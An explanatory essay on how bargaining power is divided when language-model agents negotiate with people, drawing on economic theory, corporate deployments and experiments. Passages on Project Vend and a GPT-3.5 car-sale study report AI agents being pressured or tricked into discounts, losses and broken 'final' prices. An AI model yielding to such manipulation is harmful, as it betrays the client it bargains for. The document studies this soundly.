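# Protecting weaker parties when language models negotiate against people

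## How a bargain is divided and what makes a party weaker

A negotiating agent is a language model that makes and answers offers for a person or firm, called its client, with or without the client's approval of each step. The other party, human or agent, is the counterpart. Large retailers use these agents to settle payment terms with suppliers, and online shops use them to haggle with customers. By late 2026, some shoppers in China were using their own agents to haggle with shops. One side in these bargains is often much weaker than the other and can lose money without ever learning how much.

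### Dividing the surplus

Suppose the seller of a used car has a standing offer of $8,000 from a dealer, so she will not accept less. The buyer has found an equivalent car elsewhere for $10,000 and will not pay more. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Each party's reservation price depends on their outside option, which is what they get if there is no deal. The seller's outside option is the dealer's money, and the buyer's is the other car. Any price between $8,000 and $10,000 leaves both better off than no deal, and the $2,000 difference is the surplus, the gain they can divide.

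Suppose they agree on $9,400. The seller's share of the surplus is (9,400 − 8,000) / 2,000, or 70%, and the buyer's is 30%. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which language models haggle with each other over groceries, instead reports the seller's gain minus the buyer's, as a fraction of the surplus. For the car, this measure is (1,400 − 600) / 2,000, or +0.4, where zero means an equal split.

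The equal split here is $9,000, which is also the price given by John Nash's bargaining rule. Nash proposed that two bargainers should settle where the product of their gains is largest. For the car, at price p, that product is (10,000 − p) × (p − 8,000), which peaks at 1,000,000 when p = 9,000; at $9,400 it is only 840,000. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: it treats the parties alike when their positions are alike, it never chooses a deal if another would make one party better off without making the other worse off, it does not depend on the units used to measure utility, and it gives the same answer when options the parties would not have chosen are removed.

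The Nash rule divides the money evenly only if each party's utility is linear in price and failing to reach a deal is worth zero to both. A cautious buyer does worse under the same rule. If her utility grows with the square root of the money she saves, because the first few hundred dollars matter most to her, the Nash price rises to about $9,333 and her share falls to a third.

The equal split is not a moral rule. Suppose no other car is for sale nearby and the buyer will lose her job without one. Her maximum might then rise to $12,000. The midpoint moves up to $10,000, so she pays $1,000 more for the same car and still receives half of the surplus. Nash's rule takes outside options as given, however the parties came by them. It also counts a dollar to a large firm the same as a dollar to someone behind on rent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues sensibly use the equal split as a descriptive baseline.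 A departure from 50% shows that something in the bargaining favored one side, but not whether the result was unfair.

Surplus shares are also difficult to calculate outside an experiment, because almost no one knows both parties' reservation prices. Researchers can calculate the shares in experiments because they assign those prices themselves.

### Four sources of weakness

A party can do badly because it has a poor outside option, lacks information, bargains with less skill, or has less time or patience. One person often has several of these weaknesses, but they call for different remedies, and a better assistant remedies only some of them.

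A poor outside option is the hardest weakness to fix. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, cite 1996 experiments by Weg and colleagues in which a change in outside options moved people's demands in the direction theory predicts, though not to the predicted level. An assistant can search for alternatives, and if it finds an equivalent car two towns away for $9,200, the buyer's maximum drops to $9,200 and the midpoint to $8,600 without any clever argument. If there is no such car, the assistant can't help in this way. A small supplier that sells most of its output to one retailer has the same problem, however well its software writes.

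A party may lack information about the counterpart's reservation price, the condition of the goods, or what other people pay. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay up to $10,000 can insist on $9,950, and the buyer still gains $50 by accepting. Standard theory, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues summarize it, predicts that a party who knows both limits will capture most of the surplus against a party who knows only one. When both limits are private, some worthwhile deals may fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no set of bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if participation must be voluntary and the rules must give the parties reason to report their limits truthfully.

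Contrary to the theory, the better-informed language model got the smaller share of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models each bargain against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with up to six rounds of offers. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the surplus. When only the buyer knew both, the seller took between 62% and 68%. The uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, while the informed ones made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more.

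This finding is about how these models use information, and it would be rash to conclude from it that a car buyer benefits from knowing less. Both sides in this game named their prices at the same moment and traded at the midpoint once the offers crossed, so neither could make the final take-it-or-leave-it offer that is important in the theory. A person negotiating with a firm's agent may not benefit from having less information.

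An assistant can easily supply some missing information, such as listed prices, known faults of a car model, or the terms of a warranty, but not the counterpart's private limit. The prices a seller quotes to other buyers are also hard to supply unless many buyers pool what they see. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a case from December 2025, in which Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Safeway store in Washington, the volunteers saw four different prices for a dozen eggs, ranging from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart replied that these were small tests that assigned prices at random and used no personal data, and it stopped them within two weeks of the findings' publication. Nobody was haggling in this case, but an assistant shopping for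 one customer would have seen only one price and had no reason to question it.

Between two parties with the same options, information and time, the more skilled bargainer has the advantage. A poor bargainer concedes too quickly, believes claims she cannot check, or lets the other side's opening number pull the final price towards it. Developers can also train a model to bargain more skillfully. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding only its bargaining profit, and it won better deals than the untrained version. When they trained buyer and seller together, the bargaining turned aggressive, the results favored the seller, and the total gain fell, which in this game means that more deals collapsed.

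A good assistant most directly repairs a lack of negotiating skill, because the client can use the assistant's skill instead. But if the counterpart has a better agent, a capability gap replaces the gap in skill between the two people. A capability gap is a difference in outcomes that comes from one side having the stronger model.

Patience affects how a bargain is divided because delay hurts some people more than others. In Ariel Rubinstein's classic 1982 model, two players take turns making offers, and how they divide the surplus depends on their relative patience. Fu and colleagues use a short version, a three-stage game from Ochs and Roth (1989) in which two players divide 100 points. Player 1 proposes in stages one and three, and Player 2 proposes in stage two. Each stage of delay multiplies Player 1's points by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4, so delay hurts Player 2 more.

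Now assume that both care only about points, and work backwards. In stage three Player 2 would accept next to nothing, since refusal brings zero, so Player 1 can expect about 100. Seen from stage two, that prospect is worth 60 to Player 1, so Player 2 has to offer 60 and keeps 40. Seen from stage one, those 40 points are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to Player 2. Player 1 therefore offers 16 at the start, keeps 84, and Player 2 accepts. Swap the two rates, so that Player 1 is the one in a hurry, and Player 1 keeps only 64. With the car seller in Player 1's place, that is the difference between a price of $9,680 and one of $9,280. (Player 1 stays ahead even then because of making both the first and the last offer.)

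People do not follow this arithmetic closely. In Ochs and Roth's experiments, players' rejections and counteroffers suggested that they cared about fairness as well as money. Fu and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Heggedal and McKay in which changes to the cost of delay had only small and mixed effects. Losing points in a laboratory probably puts less pressure on people than a rent payment due on Friday, but how much the cost of delay matters outside the laboratory is an open question.

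An assistant can take over the work of bargaining, such as waiting, typing and asking again. For small purchases, that work may be the only reason people do not haggle. But an assistant does not change the buyer's deadline. If she needs a car by Monday, it still has to reach a deal by then.

### Three match-ups

A firm's agent may bargain against a person, a strong agent may bargain against a person's weaker agent, or a person's agent may bargain against someone who has no help. Pooling the evidence from these three cases would be a mistake.

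When a firm's agent negotiates with a person, the person can get annoyed, turn down a profitable offer because it seems insulting, or close the window. These reactions sometimes cost the person money and sometimes protect them. They are expensive to study because researchers must recruit and pay participants. Fu and colleagues note that few experiments have examined bargaining between people and agents built on language models.

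Researchers can cheaply run thousands of bargains between agents, so most of the data come from these experiments. Agents also rarely fail to reach a deal. In the five-model comparison by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, at least 97.5% of negotiations in every condition ended in one. A client whose agent nearly always agrees has lost one of the few protections an outmatched person has, the willingness to leave without a deal. This experiment doesn't quite test a strong agent against a weak one, however, because each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

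The remaining match-up reverses the usual roles, with a consumer's model bargaining against a business's human staff. *“千问砍价”走红，不仅省下200元，还获赠199元礼品，店铺公告：请勿用AI反复议价*, published by the Nanjing newspaper 南京晨报 in November 2026, describes a fashion for having Qwen, Alibaba's AI assistant, haggle with the customer service staff of online shops. According to the article, one user got a 210-yuan iron wok for 180 yuan after the assistant repeatedly wished the shop owner prosperity. Another had it look through a shopping cart for items with room to bargain, and it got a 2,099-yuan floor washer for 1,899 yuan, plus a gift worth 199 yuan. A third saved 40 yuan on a jacket over a lunch break.

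People post their successes, so these cases don't show the average discount. They do show that haggling with AI can burden sellers. One anime merchandise shop posted a notice asking customers to stop using AI to haggle repeatedly, because it was making work difficult for its service staff. The article implies, but doesn't state, that these staff are human. If so, an employee with limited time is negotiating with a consumer who can use AI to keep haggling without tiring. On a second-hand market, the person short of time could just as easily be a private seller with one old bicycle.

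### Where firms already use negotiating agents

Walmart is the best-documented case. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that about 20% of the company's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring enough human buyers would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart turned to a chatbot from the firm Pactum. The article appeared in Harvard Business Review in November 2022, according to Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), so the early results come from software older than today's language models.

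ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that in the Canadian pilot, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of participating suppliers, against a target of 20%. Agreements took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5%. After the program spread to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the agreement rate was 68% and the savings were 3%. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* describes a system that takes Walmart's budget and needs, uses historical data to work out what price to pay, and bargains with the vendors' human representatives.

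The program is still running, and with less supervision. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) use Walmart as an example of full autonomy because its system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart had deployed Pactum's agents at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Pactum's customer page, *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, lists Walmart and claims that more than 50 large firms run $55 billion of spending through Pactum.

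How the suppliers fare is much less clear. Pactum, which sells the negotiating agent, advertises that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred it to a human, but a supplier can find the agent easier to deal with and still get worse terms. A saving of 3% doesn't show how the surplus was divided either, because nobody outside the supplier knows the least it would have accepted. Payment terms also matter. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* tells buyers that paying ten days later on $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million in cash, and it reports a median gain of 30 days where suppliers agreed to better terms for the buyer. The buyer gets this extra cash by making suppliers wait longer for payment. ASCM, a trade association for supply chain managers, concedes that less flexible terms may be unfair to Walmart's partners.

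Nibble is a haggling bot for online shops. Digital Commerce 360 explains that the retailer authorizes a low price and the shopper has to bargain down to it. The product therefore relies on the shopper not knowing that price. Its founders told Fortune (2024) that it works best for clearance stock and more expensive items. A customer who had used it to buy a mattress expected people to start sharing guides to the best price, which would be an easy way to give shoppers the information they lack. Something like this happened after the fashion retailer Oh Polly adopted the bot in 2025. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* describes a shopper who got an £88 sale dress for £76 and posted a video about it. The video drew more than 41,000 views, and another customer commented with the price she had got. Nibble once had about 300 clients and took 2% of the sales it brought in,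 but those figures are old, and it is unclear how widely shops use it now.

Bargaining on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, is less automated than its publicity might suggest. Fu and colleagues list it among the real deployments, based on a 2025 paper about a bargaining agent for its buyers and sellers. In June 2026 the platform was testing two free assistants with a limited group of users, according to 读佳's *闲鱼内测两大AI助手“鱼买买”“鱼卖卖”，丁健的AI版图复现* (2026). The buyer's assistant can ask a seller about an item's condition, its repair history and whether there is room to bargain. The seller's assistant writes listings, suggests a price from current market data and answers common questions at any hour. Neither assistant is described as agreeing a price. In November Xianyu credited AI for much of its growth, with daily users up 23% and orders up 29% year on year in the second quarter, as IT之家's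 *闲鱼：2026年第二季度日活增加23%、订单增加29%，AI成核心增长动力* (2026) reported. These figures don't show which side of each trade got the better price.

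## What happens when people bargain with a language model

The newest language model to bargain with people in an experiment appears to be OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Fu and colleagues tested at the University of Osaka in March 2026.

### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

The experiment had 78 participants, mostly undergraduates, with 26 in each of three conditions. In the first, participants bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4, and nobody received the points it won. In the third, they also bargained with GPT-5.4, but its points could become another participant's pay. Everyone played ten rounds, drawing a new role each time, and one round chosen at random paid 40 yen per point. The researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the current round, but no advice on strategy.

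The study used Ochs and Roth's three-stage game, in which delay shrinks Player 2's points faster than Player 1's. If both players cared only about points, Player 1 would open by offering 16 and Player 2 would accept.

People did nothing of the kind. Of their 390 opening offers, one was 16 and one was lower.

| | People with people | People with GPT-5.4 | People with GPT-5.4, whose points may pay another person |
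|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 such offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Bargains that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Average points for a person as Player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average points for a person as Player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

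People offered the model about three and a half points less than they offered each other, and proposed an even split far less often. GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 offers, so its offers were slightly more generous than the ones it received. Moving first was worth more against the model than against a person, because people gave less away in their opening offers and fewer bargains collapsed.

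The model also turned down about 16% of people's opening offers. In 40 of 41 refusals, its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had turned down. Its counteroffers gave the person 58 or 59 points on average and left the model about 42, worth only 17 after the delay. A client whose agent bargained like this would lose money on a single deal, although a reputation for refusing low offers can be useful when the same parties meet again.

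Offers also fell by roughly one point per round as people gained experience. In a survey afterwards, people who had faced the model reported less anger and disappointment than those who had faced a person, and were somewhat more likely to say they had tried to find the lowest offer the other side would accept.

### When another person gains from the agent's earnings

Refusals depended most on who received the model's points. People refused 18 of the 129 opening offers that gave them less than half when GPT-5.4's points went to nobody, but only 3 of 126 when its points could pay another participant. Refusing could almost never earn them more, because Player 2's points lose 60% of their value in stage two, so even all 100 would be worth only the 40 that the model had almost always offered. The people who refused were giving up money to protest against the split, and very few did so when it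 might also cost someone else money.

Accepting was the profitable choice in this game, and Player 2's average rose from 36.7 to 40.2 points. The danger is that a firm that knows nearly everyone accepts 40 would have a reason to make its sales agent try 35 and then 30. Because GPT-5.4 hardly ever offered anything but 40, the experiment can't show how low an offer people would have accepted.

In this experiment, the AI agents earned money for fellow students, whereas a firm's agent earns it for the firm. The payment rule was also unusual. Half the time, participants received what they had earned themselves, and otherwise they received what an AI agent in the same role had earned from somebody else. The researchers told them only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so they had to infer that other people's pay did too. Participants therefore had a stake in these agents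 doing well, unlike a shopper dealing with a retailer's agent. Most participants understood the rule, but many said it had not strongly affected their decisions.

The sample is also small. Each person answered several offers, so the 126 responses are not independent. The effect remains in a regression that accounts for this, though with less certainty. A firm wanting to use the effect would probably do better to mention particular people, such as a salesperson on commission or the family that owns the shop, than its shareholders.

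Having a human beneficiary reduced refusals but did not get the model better offers. A much larger experiment had a similar result. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled some players as AI, although people made every decision. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human.

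The penalty was nearly the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting for a human (£0.148 per round) or as independent (£0.160), though the data do not quite rule out a modest difference. The penalty began with the first offer. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. Players with the AI label also ended up outside the deal more often, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

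No language model took part, so these figures measure only how people respond to the label. They are therefore useful for judging what happens when someone sends an agent to bargain with a person. The agent may write better messages than its client and still start at a disadvantage, because the other person offers it less. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied a related case in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, using games in which a language model could decide for one of the players. In their ultimatum game, one player proposed how to divide 10 units of money, and the other, the responder, could only accept or refuse. If the responder refused, neither player got anything. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, people offered less when the model made the responder's decision.

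Consumers who use agents may therefore fare differently from firms that do. Human sellers make lower offers to a consumer's agent, even if they know that a person will bear the loss. A firm's agent mostly makes the offers, and customers may be less likely to refuse them if a person benefits. This is an inference from simple games, and nobody seems to have tested it with real customers.

### Refusing an unfair offer from a machine

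Researchers disagree on whether people refuse a bad offer more readily when a machine makes it. In an experiment in Osaka, people accepted human and AI offers at almost the same rate overall, but by the last five rounds they had become more likely to refuse an unfair offer from another person than one from GPT-5.4. Fu and colleagues suggest that people learn to see a stingy offer from a person as deliberate and one from a machine as nobody's fault.

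*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found the opposite in a 21-round ultimatum game. Participants rejected offers of the smaller share more often, and reported feeling worse about them, when the offers came from an AI rather than a person. When an offer gave them the larger share, they rejected it less often if it came from an AI. People seem to have fewer qualms about taking advantage of a generous offer from a machine than from a person.

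The results may conflict partly because the games differed. A refusal ends an ultimatum game, while in Osaka it led to a counteroffer. GPT-5.4 also offered the same 40 points in nearly every round, and people may have come to treat that offer like a fixed price. Neither experiment shows how customers respond when a shop's agent makes an insulting offer on something they want to buy. If they often walk away in anger, the firm has a reason to offer more.

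### Who gets the larger share

Exchanging numbers leaves out talk, which is most of what negotiators do. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) let both sides write freely. They matched students at the end of MBA negotiation courses against GPT-5, a model from August 2025. In one exercise, the student tried to sell a property to GPT-5. The two had up to six rounds of messages, and neither knew the other's reservation price. Of the 89 completed sessions, 92% ended in a deal.

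In a balanced subset of 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students took 39.7%. In the used-car example, where the seller will accept as little as $8,000 and the buyer will pay up to $10,000, the same split with GPT-5 as the buyer gives a price of about $8,794, compared with $9,000 for an even split. The seller loses about $200 and can't tell, because she never learns what the buyer would have paid.

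This is the clearest measurement so far of people losing money to a language model in ordinary bargaining. But the students were always the sellers, and they never played the exercise against each other, so part of the gap might come from the buyer's position rather than the model's skill. The students also played for course credit, feedback and a lottery, and might have tried harder if they were selling their own property. On the other hand, they had just finished a negotiation course, unlike most people who sell a house or a car.

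In a second exercise, 55 students negotiated a job offer as either the recruiter or the candidate. They had just been taught how to bargain over several issues at once, where a candidate might accept a later start date in return for a higher salary. GPT-5 also had help, from added software that tracked the other side's likely preferences and planned each round. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent matched or exceeded trained people in the settings they tested. A useful follow-up would test whether the lesson also narrows the gap in price bargaining, where there is nothing to trade and each dollar comes from the other side.

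The terms of the bargain can matter as much as skill. In *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), Chen and Huang had people play retailers and negotiate a wholesale price and an order quantity with a language model playing the supplier. Fu and colleagues report that the outcomes mostly resembled those between people. The model got higher wholesale prices and more of the surplus when the retailer bore the inventory risk and the parties could exchange only structured offers.

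Inventory risk is the risk of paying for goods that don't sell. Suppose a shop buys 100 coats at $60 each and sells them at $100. If all of them sell, it makes $4,000. If only 70 sell and the rest are worthless, it makes $1,000. Raising the wholesale price by $5 costs the shop $500 either way, which is an eighth of its profit in the first case and half in the second. A retailer facing this risk has a lot to think about besides the supplier's next offer. If the offer form has no room for text, she also can't explain why she needs a lower price. The model's advantage appeared when both difficulties were present, so it is hard to tell which one helped it. Many procurement systems ask small firms to type numbers into boxes, so the combination isn't unusual.

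The firm's instructions to its agent also change the result. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold and colleagues (2025) had people negotiate as suppliers with a buyer's chatbot based on ChatGPT, a setup similar to Walmart's. Two of their experiments used business students in a laboratory, and another used professional negotiators online. When the researchers told the chatbot to bargain competitively, it got bigger discounts and better payment terms and finished sooner. When told to bargain collaboratively, it was trusted more by suppliers, who were also happier with the outcome and more eager to deal with it again.

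A buyer that depends on its suppliers' goodwill has some reason to tell its chatbot to negotiate collaboratively, but much less reason if the suppliers have nowhere else to sell. A supplier may find the chatbot brusque, but because she can't see its instructions, she doesn't know that a few different lines would have left her with better terms.

The participants in all of these experiments bargained over imaginary goods or points. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), registered in February 2026, is a planned field experiment on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Buyers would contact real sellers with different kinds of AI help, from information about an item to advice on strategy. The experiment would also compare products whose market prices are easy to check with products whose prices are not. Because the AI helps the buyer, the private seller could be the one who loses.

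### People who get the better of a model

Models have also been easy to exploit. In *Negotiating with LLMs*, Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) invited visitors at a public event in central Europe to buy a used car from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now of only historical interest. The researchers instructed the model to negotiate hard and told it that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000. The model opened at $45,000. About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal, at an average price of about $21,700.

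Prices varied widely. About a quarter of participants failed to get below $30,000, the middle of the range, while about a tenth paid less than $10,000. Some invented defects. One buyer mentioned rust, then missing winter tires, then torn seats, and the model came down to $9,000 even though it had called higher prices final. In a pre-test, someone said that the car was worth only scrap value without an airbag, and the model offered it for $3,000. Pasting in the same sentence again lowered the offer to $2,000. After some discussion of prices in Vietnam, the price fell to $20.83. The buyer then deducted $400 for the tires, which meant the buyer was owed money.

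This was a game in front of onlookers, with no real car and no firm minimum price, so it can't be used to calculate how buyer and seller split the surplus. But it does show that the gains from a weak seller's agent went to people who were willing to push, repeat themselves or lie. Someone who politely accepted the model's second or third offer paid tens of thousands of dollars more for the same car. A weak seller's agent therefore does little for the customers who most need protection.

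Two years later, newer models still gave in to pressure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the evaluation firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees messaged it to ask for discounts, and it gave out many discount codes. It sold metal cubes at a loss and gave some items away. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. After one employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when nearly all its customers were staff, the model announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

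Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too willing to grant requests. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not also run the shop with a model that lacked this training. The shop's customers were also unusual, since many were AI company employees trying to make the model misbehave for fun.

Some evidence suggests that models make concessions even when nobody is trying to trick them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading game for groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other color, between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player valued blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both could gain if the first traded blue chips for the second's green ones. Each player proposed three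 trades, and the researchers compared the group's total gain with the largest possible gain that left nobody worse off.

The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then ran it from the same starting positions with the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also built a Bayesian agent, a program that kept a list of the values its opponents might have. It proposed the trade with the highest expected profit, based on the size of its gain and the chance that someone would accept. After each acceptance or refusal, it removed the values that didn't fit.

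In the version with three colors, people achieved 59% of the possible gain and language models up to 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%, making self-interested proposals that the other players often rejected. GPT-4o gained about as much as people did but bargained differently, proposing cautious trades that left much of the gain to the other side and were usually accepted.

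In this experiment, people played with people and each model played with copies of itself, so the models made all their concessions to other models. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a person could take advantage of GPT-4o's concessions. The results for the Bayesian agents do show that software has no general tendency to be generous. A firm whose language model concedes too much can change its instructions, train it differently or let another program set the prices.

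Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a language model ran a shop. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, both from 2025. The company made sure the model could always see what it had paid for its stock, and prompted it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

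The manager deserves little credit for the improvement. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to the checking procedures, and admits that its employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. The shop now set sensible prices and kept its margin with good-faith customers. Anthropic then handed the shop over to Wall Street Journal reporters, who still found ways to get things for free.

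## How opening offers pull the final price

An anchor is a first number that pulls later offers and the final price towards itself. It can cost a buyer money even when she knows that nobody expects her to pay that much.

### From first number to final price

The seller of the used car will take $8,000 and the buyer will pay up to $10,000, but neither knows the other's limit. The seller asks for $11,000. The buyer answers with $7,500, and they then make concessions of similar size until they meet in the middle, at $9,250. The buyer gets 37.5% of the surplus. Had the seller asked for $1,000 more and the buyer given the same answer, the final price would have been $500 higher, at $9,750, and the buyer's share would have been 12.5%.

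In this version, the higher opening price didn't affect the buyer's judgment. She offered $7,500 both times and lost money only because she matched the seller's concessions. Anchoring adds a second loss. After hearing $12,000, she may think that the car is better than it looks, or that $7,500 would be insulting, and offer $7,900 instead. The midpoint is then $9,950, which leaves her $50 of a $2,000 surplus. In general, if each extra dollar in the opening raises the counteroffer by k dollars and the parties meet halfway, the final price rises by (1 + k)/2 dollars. That is 50 cents if k is zero, and 70 cents in this example, where k is 0.4.

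An independent estimate of the car's value protects the buyer's judgment, but a high opening offer from the seller still raises the midpoint between their offers. To counter this, she has to open equally far from her estimate on the low side ($6,000 against $12,000 brings the midpoint back to $9,000) or stop matching the seller's concessions. If her assistant works out a sensible counteroffer and then splits the difference, the seller's high opening still raises the price she pays.

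### Evidence from people

*First Offers as Anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reported three experiments in which whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants and found that moving first improved a negotiator's result by 0.42 standard deviations on average. If results follow a bell curve, a first mover would do better than a second mover about 62% of the time.

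The size of the first offer mattered more than who made it. Ambitious first offers led to better results than moderate ones, by 1.14 standard deviations, and the correlation between the first offer and the agreed price was 0.62. The correlation is weaker evidence, because a stubborn seller may both ask for more and hold out longer. The effects were smaller when the parties had several issues to settle, so a weak bargainer is most exposed when haggling over price alone.

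Ambitious offers also led to more failed negotiations and left the people who received them less satisfied. In two further experiments with 2,121 people, Petrowsky and colleagues traced both effects to anger. They point out that many studies leave out failed negotiations, which makes ambitious offers look better than they are. For the car seller, raising the opening offer from $11,000 to $12,000 increases the gain on a sale from $1,250 to $1,750. The higher offer is more profitable unless it drives away more than about 29% of the buyers who would otherwise have bought. Buyers who take offence easily therefore protect other buyers as well as themselves, because they make high opening offers less profitable.

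Psychologists disagree about why the counteroffer moves too little. An old explanation is that people adjust from the anchor only until they reach a plausible number, and so stop too early. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence for this one-way adjustment. The main alternative is that a high price brings to mind facts that would justify it, such as low mileage or new tires. The experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues support this account of counteroffers. More time would help buyers who merely stopped adjusting too soon, but buyers who are thinking of reasons to pay need to look for reasons not to.

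### When the first number comes from an algorithm

An opening offer may anchor people more strongly when the offer comes from an algorithm. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies covering sales by shops to consumers, deals between firms, and trades between private individuals. Participants adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm than with a human, because they believed the algorithm was more precise and knew the market better. This belief had a stronger effect on people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, and a weaker effect when the researchers raised doubts that AI was infallible.

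Suppose the car buyer counters an $11,000 offer with $7,500 when it comes from a human but with $7,900 when it comes from an algorithm. If buyer and seller still meet halfway, she pays the algorithm $200 more. Based on these results, the customers who can least afford to pay more are the most likely to make higher counteroffers to an algorithm.

Fu and colleagues note in their review of the field that the studies were scenario-based. Participants responded to a described negotiation instead of haggling over something they were about to buy. This let researchers keep the offer the same and change only who made it, but they measured counteroffers rather than final prices. People who aren't spending their own money lose nothing by trusting the algorithm, and real shoppers might find it less embarrassing to ask a bot for a fourth discount than to ask a salesperson. The studies show a difference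 in how people reply to an offer, but whether they would end up paying more is still a guess.

The Osaka experiment seems to point the other way, because people there offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other. Perhaps the difference is that a shopper can easily believe a retailer's software knows the right price of a mattress, while no algorithm has inside knowledge of what the 100 points in that game are worth.

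### How models open and concede

Language models respond to opening prices too, though some of this may be simple arithmetic. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), three older Gemini models bought a camera from a seller that opened at either $550 or $520. The lower opening reduced the average price by $5 to $15, or 18 to 49 cents for each dollar taken off the opening price. A buyer that split the difference between the two sides' offers would get a reduction of 50 cents per dollar without any bias in its judgment.

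When newer models bargain, the opening offer still predicts the final payment, but it hardly matters which side makes it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, bargain with copies of themselves over the quantity and total payment for a wholesale order. For a given level of demand, the correlation between the opening and final payments ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. Yet buyers took 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. Both sides knew the production cost and the retail price, which is much more than a shopper facing a retailer's agent knows, so they could learn little from the opening offer about what the goods were worth.

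*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would take as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The human results came from an earlier experiment, and each model negotiated against itself 100 times.

To describe how each side conceded, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers:

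y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The center of the curve is d, and b is half the distance the negotiator is willing to move. How abruptly the offers move depends on a, and when they move depends on c. Burstiness is the size of a times b, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, and it is high when someone makes a large concession all at once. The Concession-Rigidity Index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns and 1.32/|a| is the length, in turns, of the stretch in which offers move fastest. If a is 0.66 and the negotiation lasts five turns, that stretch takes two turns and the index is 0.6. A negotiator who holds firm, moves once and holds firm again scores close to 1, and one who concedes a little on every turn scores close to 0.

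Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72 when they could talk freely. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, which means it spread its concessions over the whole negotiation. A seller who noticed this would have good reason to keep rejecting its offers.

Human offers centered near $230,000, the middle of the range, and the median human deal was exactly $230,000. As buyers, all four models instead centered their offers on $225,000, the seller's minimum. Their median deals ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, giving the buyer 65% to 100% of the surplus.

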